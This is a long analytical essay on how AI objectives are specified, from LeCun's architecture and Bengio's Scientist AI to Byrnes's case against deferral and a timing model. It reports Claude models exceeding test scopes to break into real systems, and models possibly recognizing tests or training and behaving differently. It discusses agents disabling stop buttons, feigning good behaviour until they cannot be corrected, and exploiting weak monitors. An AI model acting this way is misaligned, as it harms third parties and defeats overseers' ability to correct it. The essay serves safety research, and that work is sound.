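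LawZero's *Research* page also lists experimental work. In one study, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence whose internal representation researchers had disturbed, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, they could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which engineers use during training. This raises the possibility that a model could detect when it is being trained and behave differently, which is a reason to want a system with nothing to gain from doing so. The study doesn't show that Scientist AI would be such a system.

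LawZero had about 40 staff in July, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Its immediate goal was a guardrail for existing models, and it hadn't decided what its eventual product would be. That month LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from NVIDIA to train and test the system's core components. In September, the Canadian and German governments committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026), but Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, writes that a version of the system as large as the leading models would cost billions.

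### Users who want agents anyway

Wiblin says the biggest practical objection is that "the world wants agents, and Scientist AI isn't one". A company that wants software written and shipped won't be satisfied with the probability that a given program works. A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, adds that a system unable to act would be worse at science, because correlations alone often can't show what causes what. Laboratories that let their AI systems run experiments would therefore pull ahead. A commenter replied that a predictor could learn a lot about causes from the order of events and from how people describe them. The post's author answered that this would only index what people already know.

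The author's answer seems too strong. The predictor's data would include the results of experiments people have run, and the predictor could suggest new ones for them to try. It would still learn more slowly than a system that could try something a thousand times overnight. The post also points out that a plan for curing cancer might include building an agent to do it. Because the design treats releasing an answer as an action, a guardrail could block that plan, but only if the predictor recognized its danger.

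Bengio now accepts that people will want agents and proposes to build one from the predictor. The system would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and would choose its actions based on those estimates. In the corridor example, it would choose the careful plan. This system again has an objective, which consists of the user's request and a safety condition written by someone else, both in English.

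A clever agent might search for harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly allows, as LeCun's planner might search for errors in a score model. Bengio proposes using the same network as both agent and guardrail, and training it to avoid areas where its estimates of harm are uncertain. This would help with wrong estimates that are uncertain, but not with confident ones. He said in April 2026 that he believes the same mathematics will give the agent guarantees like the predictor's. However, the argument published that summer excludes such agents, and LawZero describes them as current research.

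The guardrail has a similar difficulty with scale. Bengio expects it to need less computing power than the agent it supervises, because it only has to predict harm, but he warns that an agent can find loopholes in a less capable monitor. Building a guardrail to match the agent would roughly double the cost of development. The company building the agent would also have to agree to install the guardrail.

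Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could turn the predictor into an unguarded agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, taking that action and reporting the result. The predictor would need no goal of its own because the user would supply one.

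## Why the objective is deferred, and whether that is safe

Somebody supplies at least part of the objective in every design so far, including those meant to work without a supplied objective. The designs differ in who supplies it, when, and in what form, and in how much their authors have worked out.

| Design | Who supplies the objective | Form | When | What its authors leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
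| AIXI | Whoever sends the reward | One number per cycle | Throughout the agent's life | What earns a reward |
| LeCun's architecture | Engineers | Fixed cost terms in code | Before the agent learns | The formula for every drive |
| Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards | Engineers choose measurements, users give feedback | A network that combines the measurements | While the agent is in use | Which combinations are safe |
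| Monty | Its developers, and perhaps later a programmer | A state to bring about | After the modules have learned their models | The top-level goal |
| Gershman's subjective functions | The agent, using Gershman's rule | The gap V − V̂ | Continually | Which goals the rule will select |
| Language models | Authors of text, raters and company staff | Text, comparisons, written principles, tests | Mostly after pretraining | How much weight each gets in the finished model |
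| Assistance games | The user, by behaving | A probability for each possible preference | While the assistant is in use | The list of preferences and a realistic model of people |
| Scientist AI | Researchers write the prediction objective, engineers the questions about harm | A target probability and a threshold | Before training for predictions, afterwards for harm | Which harms count and how much risk to accept |

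The last column partly reflects how the field defines success. Holtman (2021) points out in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* that AI researchers usually equate intelligence with maximizing a reward, and general intelligence with maximizing any reward the system is given. A design can meet that definition without specifying a reward.

Researchers also give reasons for leaving the objective unspecified. Byrnes collected and answered most of them in his 2024 reply to Dileep George, and other people had already defended several in print. His answers concern agents that plan and learn from rewards, because he was writing about the brain-like AGI that he and George both expect.

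### Goals as an optional extra

Hawkins comes closest to saying that a designer can leave goals out. If an intelligent machine is like a map, designers have to go out of their way to "design in motivations", and the easiest way to avoid bad ones is to add none.

Byrnes replies that people want AGI for jobs such as designing a factory or founding a new branch of science. These take foresight and a lot of trial and error, and he thinks a machine will do them only if it has a stake in the result. He also thinks learning needs motivation. People get good at mathematics largely by thinking about it all the time, and someone who notices they're confused will spend an afternoon sorting it out only if they care to.

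The point about learning is weaker for a system that learns from data other people have collected. A language model gets most of its knowledge this way without choosing what to study, and Scientist AI would too. The point about jobs applies to both, so if a designer leaves out the goal, the customers will choose it. Companies turned language models into agents as soon as they could, and Bengio now plans to build an agent from his predictor.

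### Good goals from intelligence alone

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued instead that the ability to choose well among conflicting goals is part of intelligence, not a separate feature that engineers might forget to install. On this view, a machine intelligent enough to cure cancer would not try to do it by killing the patients. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has made a similar argument about common sense.

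Byrnes answers that common sense combines knowing what people would want with wanting it oneself, and that a machine could have the knowledge without the desire. He asks anyone who expects good aims to emerge on their own to write out the algorithm in pseudocode and point to the step that produces them.

Pinker is right that a planner unable to weigh one goal against another would be a poor planner. The laboratory robot weighs its goals well, since it trades minutes against broken flasks exactly as cost B specifies. But it can weigh only what its cost function includes, and neither cost function has a term for the stop button.

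People might build or buy a capable machine that had no regard for them, contrary to a commercial version of the argument. Byrnes compares such a machine to slave labor, which made money for owners even though their slaves hated them and were watching for a chance to revolt. The machine could be just as profitable for as long as it gained by cooperating.

Among early humans, kind groups perhaps outcompeted groups whose members kept betraying each other. Competition could favor kind machines in the same way, but only after somebody had built one. Byrnes also expects machines to have ways of cooperating that early humans lacked and that don't require kindness, such as inspecting each other's thinking or working alongside copies of themselves.

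### Dangerous goals only by design

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. They wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". If they are right, a machine would seek power only if someone gave it that drive, and nobody has a good reason to do so.

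LeCun debated this with Stuart Russell on Facebook the same year. Russell's usual reply is that a machine sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". LeCun and Zador seem right that a world model doesn't produce a drive for power, but a machine can have a reason to seek power without such a drive, since power helps with almost any task. Byrnes allows that some motivations would be harmless, but he worries that many would not, and that nobody can yet shape an AGI's motivations precisely enough to pick the harmless ones.

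A 2026 test shows how an ordinary assignment can lead to harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and did things that affected real people and organizations, though nobody had given it the aim of harming them. The testers had left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off, so the rate for a released model could be much lower.

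### A solution that already exists

LeCun also thinks he knows roughly how to make such machines safe, by putting guardrails in the cost module, and Silver and Sutton propose an adjustable reward for the same purpose. Readers have sent Byrnes many other suggestions, and he expects all of them to fail.

Some proposed rewards, such as one for each press of a supervisor's "approve" button, have the same weakness as Silver's signals of approval, because an agent could get them by force. Rewards for flourishing or virtue are too vague to turn into code. Other proposals use a trained model as the judge, but Byrnes argues that a clever person paid to get high scores from a language model, and given years to practice, would probably become very good at tricking it.

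Asking what would happen if an agent maximized a proposed reward is an easy and useful test. Many proposals have failed it, which suggests that the problem is hard, but a later one could still pass. Claims of a solution are best supported for language models, whose developers can point to written principles and years of public use. But Lindsey, while at Anthropic, judged that alignment training often generalizes poorly even for these models.

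### Waiting for the architecture

A much better reason to wait is that an objective may need concepts that only a finished world model has. Someone who tried to define kindness in code in 2015 could have spent years on work that pretrained language models later made unnecessary. LeCun's design does not allow this delay, because engineers have to fix its intrinsic cost before the agent has learned what a person is.

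Early work may also turn out to apply to the wrong kind of system. In the comments on *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes himself wrote that each way of building AGI has a related but different alignment problem. His example was the "waluigi effect", in which a chatbot trained to play a helpful character slips into playing the opposite one. This matters a great deal to people who work on language models but not at all to his own research, and he thought that one of his recent posts would be useless to them.

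In the 2010s, much of the theory of value learning and corrigibility assumed an agent with an explicit utility function. The most capable systems of 2026 have no such function for an engineer to edit. The theory still helps explain why a machine might resist correction, but most of its proposed fixes can't be applied to these systems.

Knowing the architecture also changes what a researcher can try. Byrnes said he can assume an agent like LeCun's will have a world model and a value function in separate, known places in memory. Even if each is a mess of a trillion numbers, he said, he would know what each does and how training updates it. Another commenter doubted this, because the actor and the critic might develop partial world models of their own. If that is right, researchers will have to build these agents to learn some important facts about them.

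Byrnes grants that hoping to wait until the answer is obvious isn't crazy, but he thinks it is mistaken for brain-like designs. Researchers already know that such an agent would have a reward function, a learned critic and a planner, and this is enough to start on the problem. He also argues that George's research into exactly how the cortex learns would hardly help, because the brain's innate drives come mainly from other structures.

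These arguments are compatible because they concern different parts of the work of giving an agent an objective. A better world model would make it easier to specify an outcome such as "the patient is comfortable". It wouldn't settle whether the agent should pursue that outcome or what it may sacrifice to achieve it, and it wouldn't make the agent pursue it. The case for waiting is therefore strong for some of this work, and the share depends on the agent's design.

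### Fixing faults as they appear

George told an interviewer in 2024 that he was building AI "for the service of humanity" and saw no reason to build it in a way that made people obsolete. He expected AI to develop gradually, which would let people notice problems and adapt. LeCun has defended the same approach for years. When OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would try to solve alignment within four years, he replied that nobody just solves the safety problem for cars or rockets either, and that reliability comes from "continuous & iterative refinement".

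Engineers have handled nearly every case of specification gaming so far by fixing the flaw and trying again. In one case, a student evolved programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One program learned to request moves so far away that its opponent crashed while trying to represent the board, and won by default. A programmer can forbid such moves and rerun the search, repeating this until the programs play properly.

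Repairing a program after it fails works because the program doesn't know that it has a programmer. An agent that plans well enough would predict the repair, and if the repair would stop it from achieving its goal, it has a reason to behave well until nobody can repair it. Byrnes calls this the King Lear problem, after the king whose daughters flattered him until he had given them his kingdom. People who plan a coup also tend to wait until they expect to win, so a long period without incidents can mean that the danger is small or that it is growing.

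Late repairs also face a technical obstacle. If an agent learns its values from experience, a new penalty for disabling the stop button has no effect on its critic until the agent has disabled the button once. By then, an agent clever enough to edit its own code might have deleted the penalty.

People also need time to notice and react. Byrnes thinks a new kind of AI could go from causing obvious trouble to being able to escape control in a couple of years, or possibly in no time at all. Few people pay attention to a new algorithm while language models still outperform it. For example, George's programs may lead on a benchmark or two, but hardly any politicians have heard of them. Once an algorithm works, the chips, software and engineers that now serve language models could switch to it quickly. Byrnes guesses that such a system would reach adult competence in months rather than years, partly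 because ten copies could each talk to a different person for an hour and then pool what they had learned.

Even an obvious problem can go unsolved for decades. The Soviet Union ratified a treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s but secretly kept running a huge weapons program. With AI, people could also make money by supervising it less closely. Byrnes asks whether AGIs will eventually found and run almost all companies. George's hope that AI remains a tool suggests that they won't. But someone could start 100,000 businesses by letting AGIs act alone, rather than one good business by consulting an AGI. Owners who checked each decision would lose to rivals who didn't.

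Evidence from current systems is mixed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. One happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had accidentally left out the set that contained it. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious. So developers can still repair faults, but even one that the model did not try to hide went unnoticed for about seven months.

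It can also be hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when testers repeated the UK institute's scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models recognizing the test. If they recognized it, their good behavior in the test is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

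### The comparison with a new species

Byrnes's main argument against deferral is that researchers should work out the objective before they go any further. In his essay on LeCun, he asks readers to imagine a paper that proposes to bioengineer a new intelligent species. The paper gives only a few sentences to whether the species would care about humans or stay under their control, and anyone who followed those sentences would probably create highly capable sociopaths. Most people would want that question answered before the project continued, and he thinks they should feel the same about AGI.

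One of his reasons is that the problem may have no solution. The existence of kind people is only weak evidence that one exists, because making a kind person may require a human body and a childhood among humans at human speed, which engineers can't give a machine. If there is no solution, research on the rest of the design can only produce instructions for building something dangerous.

The other reason applies even if a solution exists. Suppose researchers finish every other part first and publish it, perhaps with the code. Anyone could then build capable agents that care only about themselves, before anyone knows how to build ones that care about people and could help defend them. Researchers can't withdraw a method once others have copied it, so for some time the only capable agents would be dangerous ones.

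Engineers have some advantages over breeders that the comparison leaves out. They can pause a program, copy it, test the copies and examine its internals. People also turned wolves into dogs by trial and error, with no theory of what made a wolf friendly. But that took thousands of years, and the wolves never understood what the breeders were doing.

Byrnes wants researchers who can choose what to work on to study an agent's motivations before they work out how it learns. He isn't asking for a law, and he told George that he, too, was unenthusiastic about governments regulating large training runs. His request seems reasonable to make of a scientist who expects to succeed, though one who thinks AGI is a century away would have less reason to agree.

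### A small timing model

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capable system takes 10 years to build and its objective takes 8 years to settle, and that 5 of those 8 years of value work need the finished architecture. If value researchers start immediately, they can do the other 3 years of work while the system is being built and settle the objective in year 15. If they wait for the capable system, they settle it in year 18. Starting early therefore shortens the period in which people have a capable system without a settled objective from 8 years to 5.

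| Assumption | Gap after an early start | Gap after waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of the 8 years need the architecture | 5 years | 8 years |
| All 8 need it | 8 | 8 |
| None need it | 0 | 8 |
| 5 need it, and half the early work suits the wrong design | 6.5 | 8 |
| 5 need it, and AI makes value work four times as fast from year 10 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 5 need it, and researchers settle the architecture in year 6 | 1 | 4 |

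In this model, starting early can shorten the gap and never lengthens it. But it takes researchers' time, and it could backfire if value work also speeds up capability. Human feedback probably advanced both values and capability in language models, since it made them more considerate and much easier to sell. An early start usually still leaves a gap, so avoiding one requires delaying the capable system or finding value work that can be done without it.

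The row for AI assistance reflects a common plan at AI companies, which hope that their models will speed up safety research. In that row, the benefit of an early start falls from 3 years to 9 months. But nobody would have settled the objective of the models doing the research, and people would have to judge whether the research was any good.

In the last row, researchers know the architecture four years before they have a capable system. Those who begin at once finish a year late, and those who wait for the architecture finish four years late instead of eight. The good reasons for waiting concern the architecture, so they don't justify waiting until the machine works. Early publication would help value researchers use those four years, but it would also help rivals build the machine.

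The four years may not be available. A reader of Byrnes's reply to George suggested that language models might become just good enough to design a better architecture within a year or two. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. In the first row of the table, building the system in 5 years instead of 10 would leave both gaps unchanged, because there would still be time for the 3 years of early work. Building it in 1 year would allow only a third of that work, and the gap after an early start would grow from 5 years to 7.

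### Risk that is low because ability is limited

The danger of such a gap depends on what the system can do in the meantime. Language-model companies are arguably in a gap like this now, since their models are widely used and their methods for shaping values are unfinished. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined one company's argument that the danger is small.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted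 that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

Anthropic's own argument also relies on its models having limited ability. The first claim on this subject in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious things without anyone noticing. One limitation the report lists is that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger.

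A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), covers the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Someone who favors fixing faults as they appear could reasonably welcome these findings, because the faults are appearing while the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. But a developer who relies on that weakness for safety needs another safeguard before the models become strong, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that the developer may not know when that will happen.

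### Anthropic's delay

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30 he published a second essay, which announced a training delay at Anthropic, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

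According to the passage by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it had decided that its next generation of models would need a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and related projects.

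The delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities very little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's model predicts a median postponement of 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The figure is small because the company's other research continues. Six weeks would be about 2% of the 5-year gap in the timing model, and three days would be less than 0.2%.

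Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the company kept doing this, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain "an extra year or two".

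Moving 100 people could matter more than any of these waits, because it should shorten the value work as well as slow down capability. None of these estimates measures that effect.

People who want a slowdown disagree about how much time the work on values needs. Amodei opposes a full pause. He thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks it would probably also take an international agreement.

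If Lifland is right, the six-week delay is far too short to matter directly. It does show that a leading company can hold back a more capable model because its alignment isn't good enough yet. But because of competition, even six weeks seemed long to the person who chose it, and a company that found it needed five years would be under far more pressure.

### What an architecture paper could state

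Nobody can expect a paper about a new architecture to contain a finished reward function for a machine that doesn't exist. It could still describe the place where the objective goes. For the laboratory robot, that might take a few lines:

| What to state | Entry for the laboratory robot |
|---|---|
| Who writes the objective and who may change it | The engineers write it, and the laboratory manager must approve changes |
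| What it takes as input | Minutes and breakages, as the world model predicts them |
| What happens when the world model changes | Engineers check again that "breakage" still means a broken flask |
| The best-scoring behavior anyone has found | Disabling the stop button, with a cost of 3 |
| What the agent gains by preventing correction | 4 points, compared with the careful plan |
| What must be settled before anyone builds a stronger version | How to make the planner leave the button and the staff alone |

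To write the fourth line, the authors have to look for the no-stop plan, and the fifth gives readers a number to argue about. For a learned objective, the entries would be longer and less certain. Byrnes asks for pseudocode for the same purpose, since a critic can work through it step by step, unlike a sentence about empathy.

A paper could also separate the constraints that engineers can already build from those that need research. Holtman describes an advertising system in which one module lists the possible ads and another removes the illegal ones, such as gambling ads for minors, before the system shows the most profitable ad that remains. The legal filter is an expert system, a type of software most popular in the 1980s, and programmers can write its rules by hand after talking to the company's lawyers. He warns that machine-learning researchers tend to propose a project in which a neural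 network learns to turn laws into rules when they are asked for a law-abiding AI. A demand that engineers could meet now then has to wait for a research breakthrough.

His filter works because an ad is a single action from a known list. The no-stop plan is a sequence of actions that breaks no rule a lawyer would have thought to write, so the filter would leave the hard part of the robot's problem unsolved. Holtman also wants everyone affected by a system to help decide what counts as "aligned". An architecture paper can't settle that alone, but it can show where the result would enter the design.

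The obvious objection is that a vision paper doesn't have to work out where the objective comes from. LeCun described his paper as a vision and posted it for open review to get comments. Its other modules would also be much harder to build than a short description suggests. On this view, a sketch that draws detailed criticism has served its purpose. Byrnes raises the objection himself and answers it with the analogy of a new species, since someone proposing to create one couldn't treat its attitude to people as one more detail to fill in later.

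The objection seems right that an early sketch can't be expected to include a working formula for a drive toward human joy. But the sketch could say in one sentence that the formula is missing and that the design isn't safe to build without it. LeCun wrote something like that about the configurator, but he presented the objective as the easy part.
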